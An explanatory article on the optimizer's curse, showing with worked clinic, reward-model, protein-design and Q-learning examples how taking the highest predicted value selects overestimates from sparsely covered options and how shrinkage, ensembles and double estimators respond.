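# Why choosing the highest predicted value favours errors where data are sparse, and what variation between training runs shows

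## What does a learned decision rule do, and what does it need from its data?

A learned decision rule uses past data to predict how each of several options would turn out, then chooses among them based on those predictions. The simplest version, called the argmax rule after the mathematical notation "arg max", takes the option with the highest predicted value. Such rules help select treatments for patients, answers from language models, and designs for proteins or materials. They learn from data that someone else's choices produced, and these data usually cover some options well and others hardly at all.

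### Three cases

IgA nephropathy is an inflammatory kidney disease and a leading cause of kidney failure. Trials of corticosteroids against it have given conflicting results, and the drugs can have life-threatening side effects, so doctors want to know which patients benefit. In *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, Hölscher, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used the records of 1,022 patients to train one model on those who had received steroids and another on those who had not. Together, the two models gave any patient's expected time without disease progression, with and without steroids. Further models turned these predictions into an estimated benefit for each patient. A plain argmax rule would treat everyone whose estimated benefit is above zero. Hölscher and colleagues used a stricter rule, recommending steroids only for the third of patients with the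 highest estimates.

Language models offer a purer example in best-of-n, the practice of drawing n answers to the same prompt and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a second model, trained on human preferences (typically people's choices between two answers) to score the first model's answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats the reward model's score as an imperfect stand-in for a true reward that nobody observes directly, such as the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of a reply. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, notes that best-of-n leaves the answering model's weights unchanged. Any gain or loss therefore comes from the choice among the answers.

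Engineers face the same problem when they must find a new design using only data from past experiments. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this field, in which researchers fit a predictor, called a surrogate, to past designs and then search for the design it rates highest. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to GB1, a small protein that binds to antibodies. They trained neural networks on the measured binding of variants with one or two mutations, then searched for sequences with high predicted binding at 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. GB1 has more than 10^70 possible sequences, so the experiments had measured almost none of the sequences the rule could choose from.

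### Notation

Write x for the situation and a for an option. The true mean outcome Q\*(x,a) is the average result if one takes option a in situation x, and Q(x,a) is the model's prediction of it. The argmax rule takes

â(x) = arg max over a of Q(x,a).

The logging policy is the person or program that chose the options in the data. The propensity of option a in situation x is the probability that the logging policy chose a in x.

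| | Situation x | Options a | Outcome | Logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | the patient's age, kidney function, biopsy | steroids or no steroids | time without progression | the treating doctors |
| Best-of-n | the prompt | the n answers | quality of the answer | the models that wrote the answers people compared |
| Design | the same throughout | protein sequences | binding strength | the experimenters who picked variants to test |

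### What a record shows

Each record holds a situation, the option taken and its result. If a patient took steroids, for example, the record doesn't show what would have happened without them. Every option has a potential outcome, but the data show only the outcome of the option taken. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the fundamental challenge of causal inference. A model has to infer the outcomes of the other options from other records.

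How well it can do so depends on the logging policy. In the 558 patients on whom Hölscher and colleagues tested their method, 112 had received steroids, an average propensity of 0.20. The propensity may be much higher or lower for particular kinds of patient, and the study had to estimate it from the patients' characteristics because doctors do not write down probabilities. Combinations of situation and option that rarely or never appear in the data form a sparse region, and the best option may lie there. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies this as the key difficulty of the design problem, where past experiments may poorly cover the region containing the good designs.

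A model trained on records of human decisions can also be biased by what the records omit. If doctors give a drug mainly to sicker patients, and the records don't show how sick they were, the drug will look worse than it is. A model can predict the result of a treatment from such records only if they contain the variables that influenced both the choice and the outcome, or if a specialised method makes up for the missing ones (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024, *From algorithms to action*). A larger dataset does not remove this bias, even if it covers every option well.

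### Held-out accuracy and the quality of decisions

Developers usually test a model on records held out of training, which come from the same logging policy as the training data. Held-out accuracy is therefore an average over the options that policy chose, each weighted by its propensity.

In a hypothetical clinic, doctors treated 400 patients of one kind with treatment A, B or C, and gave C to only four of them. A simple model predicts the recovery rate for each treatment as the share of past patients who recovered after receiving it.

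| Treatment | Propensity | Past patients | Recovered | Prediction Q | True rate Q\* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 280 | 171 | 0.61 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| B | 0.29 | 116 | 74 | 0.64 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | +0.35 |

If the true recovery rate is 0.40, three or more of four patients will still recover about 18 per cent of the time. The model looks very accurate on new patients of the same doctors, with an average absolute error of 0.013. For 1,000 held-out patients it predicts 620 recoveries. The expected number is about 612, and chance alone shifts the observed number by about 15 either way. But the argmax rule now gives C to everybody, and the recovery rate drops to 40 per cent. The doctors' own mixture of treatments achieved 61 per cent, and giving everybody B would have achieved 65 per cent. This is a small example of the optimizer's curse, the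 tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate.

A short derivation shows which errors matter. Let a\* be the best option and â the one that the rule takes. The loss from the choice is Q\*(x,a\*) − Q\*(x,â). Because the rule preferred â, Q(x,â) is at least as large as Q(x,a\*), and it follows that

loss ≤ [Q\*(x,a\*) − Q(x,a\*)] + [Q(x,â) − Q\*(x,â)].

The right-hand side of the inequality adds the amount by which the model underrates the best option to the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. In the clinic, the sum is 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.36, and the actual loss is 0.25. The inequality does not include propensities, so an error on a rare option counts in full, whereas the held-out average gives the same error a weight of one hundredth.

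Held-out accuracy can still limit the loss if no propensity is too small. In *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) prove that if every option has a propensity of at least τ in every situation, the average loss is at most 2/√τ times the root-mean-square error of the predictions, measured against the true means under the logging policy. This bound grows without limit as τ approaches zero. In the clinic, the error is 0.036. With τ = 0.01, the multiplier is 20 and the bound is 0.73, which is almost useless for a recovery rate. If the doctors had used each treatment at least a quarter of the time, the same error would have capped the loss at 0.15.

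The usual error measure for reward models has the same weighting. Huang and colleagues define a reward model's error as the squared difference from the true reward, averaged over the language model's answers according to how often it gives them. Errors on rare answers therefore barely affect the average. But best-of-n is more likely to sample rare answers when n is large, and it returns one if it scores highest.

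Benchmarks often report how frequently a reward model ranks two answers in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this figure may mislead when the benchmark's answers differ substantially from those the model will score in use. Choosing among several answers is also harder, so a pairwise score overstates how often best-of-n will return the best one. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that covers diverse preferences, a leading reward model orders about 70 per cent of pairs correctly, while the strongest one finds the best of four answers only 49 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 and 25 per cent. If a model had an independent 70 per cent chance of ranking the best answer above each of the other three, it would find that answer only 34 per cent of the time, so the drop from 70 to 49 is not by itself evidence that selection favours errors.

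Fahlberg and colleagues found a gap between prediction and design in laboratory tests of proteins. Their convolutional networks, which look for patterns along the whole protein, predicted well for variants with four mutations, already beyond the training data. But when asked to propose designs with 5, 10 or 20 mutations, these networks tended to do worse than simpler ones. Nearly all the simpler networks' designs with 5 or 10 mutations bound more strongly than the natural protein. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion, that accurate prediction is not enough for finding good designs.

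In medicine, a model can also fail because it does not compare treatments at all. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues imagine a model that predicts lung-cancer patients' survival from tumour growth rate and ignores their treatment. It correctly predicts short survival for fast-growing tumours. A doctor might conclude that radiotherapy is no longer worthwhile for these patients, although fast-growing tumours respond to it better. The model has learned the average of Q\*(x,a) over the doctors' past choices, which does not show how outcomes differ between treatments. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that checks after deployment can miss the harm too. Once the doctors withhold radiotherapy, patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the model separates long from short survivors even better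 than before. The paper's proof covers a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past policy that treated everyone or no one. Under such a policy the alternative has a propensity of zero, so no held-out record could have revealed its effect.

### Noise, ignorance and confidence

Two patients with the same characteristics and the same treatment may fare differently. This spread of outcomes around Q\*(x,a) is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about Q\*(x,a) itself due to lack of data. Treatments A and C in the clinic are equally noisy, because an outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49 whether its probability is 0.60 or 0.40. But the standard error of the recovery rate, which measures how far an observed share typically lies from the true one, is 0.03 for the 280 patients on A and 0.24 for the four on C. Another 396 patients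 on C would reduce its standard error to about 0.02 but would not change the noise.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues make a related distinction when they break down the shortfall of a learned rule. They separate the error caused by noisy outcomes and a finite number of situations from what they call bandit error, the additional error caused by seeing the outcome of only one option per record instead of all of them. Bandit error corresponds only loosely to ignorance, because they assume throughout that every option has a propensity above a fixed floor. It would exist even in data without a sparse region.

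A predicted probability describes how much outcomes vary, not how much data supports the prediction. The 0.75 for treatment C means that three in four patients should recover. It is based on four patients, while the 0.61 for treatment A is based on 280, but nothing in the two figures shows this difference. A reward model likewise returns a score with no indication of how much data supports it. Here, a "confident" prediction is a high point estimate or a high probability given without warning that data are missing. Far from their training data, some of the GB1 networks predicted binding values that Fahlberg and colleagues judged too extreme to be plausible.

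### Random seeds and ensembles

Where records are missing, a neural network's prediction depends partly on chance. Training starts from random initial weights and usually goes through the records in random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. The random seed is the number that determines all these random choices, so changing it produces a different network even when the records, architecture and training objective stay the same.

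An ensemble is a set of models whose predictions are combined, for example by averaging them. Fahlberg and colleagues built theirs from 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their initial weights, which are just one of the things a seed controls. The networks agreed closely within two mutations of the natural protein, but their predictions diverged more with each further mutation. They suggest that the data leave many of a network's hundreds of thousands or even millions of weights undetermined, so these weights remain influenced by their random starting values. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) describes the same weakness, noting that a small change in the weights can greatly change predictions away from the data.

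The variance of a prediction across seeds, or seed variance, measures how much that prediction depends on the random draws in training. It doesn't measure noise in the outcome, since a hundred networks can all predict exactly 0.60 for an outcome that is nearly a coin toss. It also doesn't capture all the uncertainty that comes from limited data, because every network learned from the same records. The clinic's model, for example, has no random step, so retraining it on the same 400 patients always gives 0.75 for treatment C, with a seed variance of zero despite an error of 0.35.

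## Why does taking the highest estimate select errors from sparse regions?

Only four patients in the clinic had received treatment C, but three of them had recovered, so the argmax rule gave it to everyone. The optimizer's curse arises even when every option has the same number of records and no estimate is biased. Uneven data make it worse, because an unreliable estimate can be the highest by a wide margin.

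### Equally reliable estimates

Suppose k options have true values μ₁ to μₖ, and the estimate Vᵢ of each option is its true value plus an error that averages zero. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, which averages max μᵢ. Therefore

E[max Vᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ,

and the inequality is strict unless the best option always gets the highest estimate. The option that the rule picks cannot be worth more than max μᵢ, so on average it is worth less than its estimate. This happens although each option, taken by itself, has an error of zero on average. A lucky error helps an option to win, so the errors of winners are mostly positive.

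If all the true values are equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen option's average overestimate depends only on the number of options and the errors' standard deviation (SD).

| Number of options | 2 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner, in SDs | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

With k options, the overestimate always stays below √(2 ln k) standard deviations. It keeps growing slowly as options are added. Going from ten options to a hundred adds about one standard deviation.

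Harrison and March described this kind of disappointment in 1984. As the forum essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recounts, they called the difference between an outcome and its estimate the "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler gave the effect its present name in *The Optimizer’s Curse* (2006) and analysed it for decision analysts, who rank projects by their estimated value.

The curse weakens when the true values lie far apart, because errors in the estimates then seldom change the ranking. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart and whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1.

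| Δ | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At Δ = 1, the rule finds the best option almost three-quarters of the time, but the predicted value of its choice is still half a standard deviation too high. The original paper put this overestimate at 0.22 standard deviations because of a mistake in the simulation.

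Developers of language-model systems run into the curse when they try many prompts on the same benchmark questions and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows, in simulations and in tests on the question-answering benchmark MMLU-Pro, that such scores can be too optimistic and can change which system seems worth deploying. If a prompt answers 60 per cent of all possible questions correctly, its score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With ten such prompts and independent errors, the best score would be about 5 points too high. In practice the errors are correlated because all the prompts are tested on the same questions, and error that all the prompts share doesn't affect which one scores highest. A correlation of ρ therefore multiplies the overestimate by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would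 halve it.

### Shrinkage towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what true values one would expect before seeing the estimates. In the simplest case, the true values have a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate Vᵢ has a normal error with standard deviation σᵢ. Bayes' rule then gives the revised estimate

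m + wᵢ(Vᵢ − m), where wᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²).

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards m. Less reliable estimates have a smaller weight wᵢ and are pulled more strongly.

Suppose ten options have true values drawn from a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors in their estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest raw estimate averages 2.18, but the true value of the option with that estimate averages only 1.09. Because the prior and the errors have the same variance, shrinkage halves each estimate. This lowers the average of the highest estimate to 1.09, which matches the option's average true value.

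The revised estimate corrects for selection because it is the average true value given all the estimates. The raw estimates are unbiased when the true values are held fixed, but the decision-maker knows only the estimates. Since the estimates also determine which option wins, knowing that an option has won adds no information, and the winner's revised estimate needs no further correction.

When all the estimates are equally reliable and share one prior, shrinkage gives them the same weight and leaves their order unchanged. The argmax rule then picks the same option as it would without shrinkage, so the curse inflates the forecast for that option without making the choice worse.

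### Unequally reliable estimates

That changes when some estimates are much noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. Nine of them hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. The tenth holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the tenth box.

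A sparse region can even make the worst option look best. For example, suppose nine covered options each have a true value of 0 and an error SD of 0.1, while one sparse option has a true value of −0.5 and an error SD of 1. If single outcomes have an SD of 1, these errors correspond to 100 records for each covered option and one for the sparse option. All ten estimates are unbiased.

The highest of the nine covered estimates averages 0.15. The sparse option's true value is −0.5, so its error must be roughly 0.65 or more for its estimate to exceed that average. A standard normal error is that large about 26 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would select the sparse option only 10 per cent of the time, so the argmax rule more than doubles the chance of getting the worst option.

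When the sparse option has the highest estimate, that estimate averages about 0.75, which is 1.25 above the option's true value. When a covered option has the highest estimate, the estimate is only 0.15 too high on average. Over all cases, the chosen option's estimate averages 0.31 but its true value averages −0.13, while choosing any covered option would have given 0.

The danger grows quickly if there are more sparse options of the same kind beside the nine covered ones.

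| Sparse options | Chance that one of them wins | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | −0.13 |
| 5 | 77% | −0.39 |
| 10 | 95% | −0.47 |

In protein design, far more options lie in regions where data are sparse than in well-covered ones. But the table assumes that errors are independent, and a model's errors on similar proteins tend to rise and fall together. A million similar sequences therefore give far fewer than a million independent chances of a large error.

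Shrinkage can change which option is chosen when the estimates are unequally noisy. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 gives the covered estimates a weight of 0.96 and the sparse estimate a weight of 0.20. A sparse estimate of 0.75 then shrinks to 0.15, while a covered estimate of 0.15 shrinks only to about 0.14. After shrinkage, the sparse option has the highest estimate only 12 per cent of the time.

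This result depends heavily on the prior, which largely determines the estimate in a sparse region. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the sparse estimate would keep 96 per cent of its value and be chosen almost as often as without shrinkage. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it would keep 0.25 per cent, and the rule would almost never take a sparse option, even one worth far more than the rest. For covered options, the choice of prior hardly matters unless it is extreme, because the data outweigh it.

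Hierarchical models estimate the prior from the whole set of estimates. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), for example, gives the true effects of many experiments a normal prior with a common mean and a global scale. It adds a local factor for each experiment, so some estimates shrink more than others. A common mean is reasonable if nothing distinguishes the options in advance, but a logging policy often avoids an option for a reason. If doctors rarely prescribe a drug because they have seen it do harm, its true value is probably lower than that of common treatments, and a prior learned mainly from common treatments will bias its estimate upward.

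Shrinkage also needs σᵢ, the size of each estimate's error. The clinic could calculate it from the number of patients, but a neural network or a reward model normally gives only a prediction. The formula treats the error as random noise with a mean of zero, so it does not correct a model whose wrong shape would cause the same mistake with any amount of data.

### Why predictions are worse where records are few

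The simplest reason is that averages of fewer records vary more by chance. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of records, so an option with a hundredth of the records has ten times the standard error. Models that learn from all the records together can reduce this error by applying what they learn about one option to another. Their errors in sparse regions depend on how well this works.

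Let R(x,a) = Q(x,a) − Q\*(x,a) be the prediction error for option a in situation x. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that a model overestimates the value of a rule by the average of R over the options that the rule takes. For the argmax rule, this is

E[R(x, â(x))].

Training usually minimises the squared error on the records, so it gives errors on rare options as little weight as held-out accuracy does. In the clinic, the error on treatment C adds 0.01 × 0.35² = 0.0012 to the mean squared error, about as much as an error of only 0.04 on treatment A would. So a model that cannot fit both treatments well will give up accuracy on C for a small improvement on A.

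Even a model that fits every record perfectly has to guess between and beyond them. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) explains the problem with the sine function. Between −π and π, the sine is almost identical to the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880.

The sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007 in that interval, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. The paper proves that infinitely many processes can agree arbitrarily closely on any finite range of training data and differ arbitrarily outside it. If noise hides the small differences within the range, no test on data from that range can identify the true process. Two models with indistinguishable training losses can therefore make opposite predictions about an untried option.

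The model's built-in assumptions determine which of these functions it learns. A periodic model will continue the sine wave outside the interval, while a polynomial will rise steeply. Either assumption may be right, but records from inside the interval cannot show which.

### How neural networks extrapolate

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight path from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there each output changes at a constant rate.

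This can make classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of several classes, very confident about inputs unlike any in their training data. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. When the scores follow straight lines with different slopes, these differences grow without limit. If two classes start with equal scores that move apart by 0.5 per unit of distance, the leading class has a probability of 73 per cent after 2 units and 99.3 per cent after 10.

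*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence of ReLU classifiers approaches 100 per cent far from the training data in almost every direction, provided only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in a region. Hein and colleagues also multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until a network classified them with 99.9 per cent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

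The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not cover ordinary images, whose pixels have a minimum and a maximum value. In the experiments, however, confidence was also high within these limits. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, compared with 95 per cent on new images from its classes. By contrast, Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near particular training points, give all classes almost the same probability when the input is far from the data.

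Decision rules more often use predictions of a quantity, such as months of survival or binding strength, and in these cases the straight lines appear in the prediction itself. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained ReLU networks on points from a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the last data points, the networks typically continued the trend they had learned at the edge. This is a problem for the argmax rule. If the predicted benefit of a drug is still rising at the highest dose in the records, the network will predict even more benefit from higher, untested doses, and the rule will choose the highest dose available.

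Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, after training on certain datasets, very wide networks of this type can make predictions that grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. Their result concerns the average over all random initial weights, so averaging many training runs would not remove the growth. If the network contains at least one layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size, the average prediction stays within a fixed bound, whatever the training data and however far away the input. But a bounded prediction can still be badly wrong. The normalised networks flattened out soon after the last data point, even when the true line kept rising, and the bound may lie far above any possible outcome.

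Other types of unit do not necessarily help. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, that grew in both directions, even though a single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens out in the other.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs became less familiar, networks' predictions often moved towards a constant rather than becoming erratic. This constant was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a network that predicts recovery rates, it would be roughly the average rate in the records. Such a network would not predict exceptionally high rates for untested options, so the argmax rule would usually select a well-tested option with above-average results.

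But predicting the overall average is cautious only if the alternatives are at least average. For example, severely ill patients might recover 30 per cent of the time on one common treatment and 35 per cent on another, in a hospital where 60 per cent of all patients recover. If the network falls back on the overall average for a treatment that nobody has tried on such patients, it will predict 60 per cent, and the rule will choose the untested treatment.

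The two lines of evidence come from different networks and tasks, and they do not establish how a new model will behave in a particular sparse region. In the experiments in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), predictions were inaccurate even for inputs close to the training data and became worse farther away. For the curse to occur, it is enough that some predictions in the sparse region are too high and that nothing in the output marks them as doubtful.

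### A line fitted to a tent

Errors of this kind can survive unlimited data. Bastani and colleagues demonstrate this with a treatment that can take any value t between 0 and 1, which one can think of as a dose. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of y at the dose 1 − ε, then falls to 0 at the maximum dose. Plotted against the dose, it looks like a lopsided tent:

f\*(t) = yt / (1 − ε) up to the peak, and f\*(t) = y(1 − t) / ε beyond it.

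The records come from an ideal experiment. It assigns doses at random, with all doses equally likely, and there are infinitely many patients and no noise. The analyst fits a straight line βt through the origin by least squares. The best slope is the average of t·f\*(t) divided by the average of t². These averages are (2 − ε)y/6 and 1/3, which gives

β = (1 − ε/2) y.

The line rises all the way, so the argmax rule picks the maximum dose. The model predicts an outcome of (1 − ε/2)y there, almost as good as the true peak, but the actual outcome is 0. Meanwhile, the mean squared error of the line is

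ε(4 − ε)y² / 12 ≤ εy² / 3,

and it approaches zero as the falling side of the tent becomes narrower.

With y = 1 and ε = 0.01, the model predicts 0.995 for the chosen dose. Its typical error over all doses is 0.058, and it explains 96 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Yet the chosen dose is worth nothing, and a slightly lower one would have given the best possible result. The model's errors are concentrated in the last hundredth of the range, and the rule chooses a dose from there.

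The cause is misspecification, meaning that no model of the chosen type can represent the truth. A straight line through the origin cannot rise and then fall, as the truth does. More data therefore do not help, and retraining on another infinite sample gives the same line. The standard error is zero, so shrinkage based on it would not help either.

Bastani and colleagues admit that the sudden collapse from y to 0 is unrealistic, but they needed it because their example has only one dimension. With a wider falling side, the line would still be highest at the maximum dose, but its poor fit would be easier to notice. Real problems involve many characteristics of patients and options, so a simple model can be wrong in many more places. Some of its errors will be positive, and taking the highest prediction can select these even if the errors average zero. This argument is plausible, but the tent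 example does not show how often this happens or how large the losses are.

A more flexible model would avoid the error in this example, because one record in a hundred lies beyond the peak and there are infinitely many records. In a trial with 100 patients, however, only about one would have received a dose that high, so the falling side of the tent would have to be estimated from a single outcome. Analysts also constrain flexible models to stop them from fitting noise, and Bastani and colleagues show with a second example, which uses ridge regression, that this constraint can produce the same kind of error.

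### What underestimates cost

Predictions in sparse regions can be too low as often as they are too high. In the ten-option example, the sparse option's error is negative half of the time. These underestimates do no harm, because the option is bad and the rule is right not to choose it. When the rule does choose a sparse option, the error is nearly always an overestimate, even though the estimates as a whole are unbiased.

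Underestimates cause losses when the sparse option is the best one. If its true value were +0.5 instead of −0.5, the argmax rule would miss it about 36 per cent of the time and lose 0.5 each time, an average loss of 0.18. The average loss when the sparse option is bad is only 0.13, so a single underestimate can be at least as serious as a single overestimate. When the rule does choose the good sparse option, the estimate is still too high on average, at 1.09, more than twice the true value.

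An underestimate leads to a worse choice only if it affects an option better than the one the rule would otherwise take, whereas an overestimate can do so by lifting any worse option above the best one. When a few good options compete with thousands of poor ones that have hardly any records, there are therefore far more opportunities for a harmful overestimate than for a harmful underestimate. This argument would be much weaker if most sparse options were good.

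Overestimates can also do more harm than underestimates. If an underestimate leads the rule to pass over an excellent but rare treatment, patients still get a treatment with a known record. In the clinic, they would get B, which works slightly better than the doctors' own mixture of treatments. They miss a possibly large improvement, but they are no worse off than before. An overestimate can leave them much worse off than they are now, as happened with treatment C.

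Missed improvements are also hard to discover. If the clinic keeps recording results after it adopts the rule, poor outcomes on C will soon lower the estimate for C. But if the clinic wrongly rejects an option, it gets no new records for that option, so the low estimate can persist indefinitely. Collecting data this way therefore corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. With a fixed dataset, there are no new results to correct either kind of error, and in methods that train a model on its own maximised predictions, an overestimate can spread to the estimates of other options.

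## What happens when a model learns from its own maximised estimates?

The clinic makes one decision per patient, so its overestimate for treatment C distorts only the figure for C. Many other problems require a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A walking robot, for example, takes each step from wherever the last one left it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for such problems, and its terms for the situation, the option and the decision rule are state, action and policy. Q-learning, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a model partly on the model's own highest estimate for the next state. An overestimate in a sparse region can therefore spread to the estimates for actions that the data cover well.

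### The training target

An action is worth its immediate reward plus whatever the agent, the robot or program that acts, can earn afterwards. The records show what the logging policy went on to earn, which may be much less than the best policy would. Q-learning fills the gap with an estimate. If a record shows that action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′, the target for Q(s,a) is

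r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If the action ends the episode, the target is r because there is no next state. The algorithm moves Q(s,a) towards its target and repeats this for other records, many times over. Researchers call this method bootstrapping because the model learns from its own estimates. The maximum covers every action available in s′, including actions never recorded there.

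### Tracing one inflated value

Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are three states. In state 1, the agent can stop and earn 2, or continue to state 2 and earn 0. It can only continue from state 2 to state 3, which also earns 0. In state 3, it can finish normally and earn 1, or take a shortcut that ends the episode and earns 0. The best policy is to stop in state 1, because continuing is worth at most 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

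The records cover every action except the shortcut, for which the model's estimate happens to be 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, each update in this example replaces the old estimate with the target.

| Update | Action in the record | Target | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finish in state 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | continue in state 2 | 0.9 × max(1, 5) = 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | continue in state 1 | 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 | 0.81 |
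| 4 | stop in state 1 | 2 | 2 |

In state 1, the argmax rule selects continuing, with an estimate of 4.05, over stopping, with an estimate of 2. It then reaches state 3, takes the shortcut and earns nothing. Even thousands of records of both actions in state 1 would not correct this, since each one produces the same target. No record contains the shortcut, so no update changes its estimate of 5.

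An agent that can act corrects the error by following its own policy once. It takes the shortcut, earns 0 and lowers its estimate for the shortcut to 0. The next updates give 0.9 for continuing in state 2 and 0.81 for continuing in state 1, and from then on the agent stops immediately.

In a neural network, the inflated estimate can rise further during training. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) explains that raising the value of a recorded action may also raise the values of similar unrecorded actions, which then raise the next target. Suppose a recorded action earns 1 and returns to the same state, so its true value is 10 when γ = 0.9. If the network always rates some unrecorded action 5 per cent higher, each update sets the estimate to 1 plus 0.945 times its old value, and it settles at about 18. If the gap is 20 per cent, the multiplier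 is 1.08 and the estimate grows without limit.

### Noise and double estimators

Overestimation also occurs when no data are missing. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain why Q-learning often failed when researchers replaced a table of values with a neural network or similar model. Such models make small errors even where they have data. If n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and evenly spread between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high by an average of

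ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions, this excess is two-thirds of ε. It is another case of the optimizer's curse, but bootstrapping also carries the excess, multiplied by γ, into the estimates for earlier states, where taking another maximum adds to it. In a task that keeps returning to similar states, the total can reach γ/(1 − γ) times the excess from a single maximum, or 19 times at γ = 0.95.

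Even a small overestimate can mislead an agent that is far from its goal. The correct values of neighbouring states sixty steps from a reward of 1 differ by at most about 0.006, whatever the discount factor. Thrun and Schwartz calculate that with five actions, Q-learning will probably fail to learn a path of this length if ε exceeds 0.0094. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle. Their most successful model failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the weaker models often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

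*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated the problem with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or stop playing for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 updates of every action, with γ = 0.95, ordinary Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different step-size schedule reduced this to about $9.60. Random payouts and repeated maximisation produced these overestimates even though no region of the data was sparse.

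Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate experience. To update A, the algorithm lets A choose the next action but takes that action's value from B:

r + γ Q_B(s′, arg max over a′ of Q_A(s′,a′)).

An overestimate in A can still lead to the wrong action being chosen. But B's error for that action is independent of A's and averages zero, so choosing the action no longer inflates its estimated value. Any remaining bias is downward, because no action is worth more than the best one. In the roulette game, this double estimator reached realistic values much sooner than ordinary Q-learning. It also collected far more reward in a small maze with random rewards, although its value for the starting state was not much more accurate after 10,000 steps.

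### Extrapolation error

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) study agents that learn only from fixed data. They use the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a model gives to unseen combinations of state and action. They prove that if a model stores its values in a table, Q-learning from fixed data finds the best policy for a different problem, in which every unrecorded action ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial estimate. In the three-state example, the different problem has a shortcut with an actual reward of 5.

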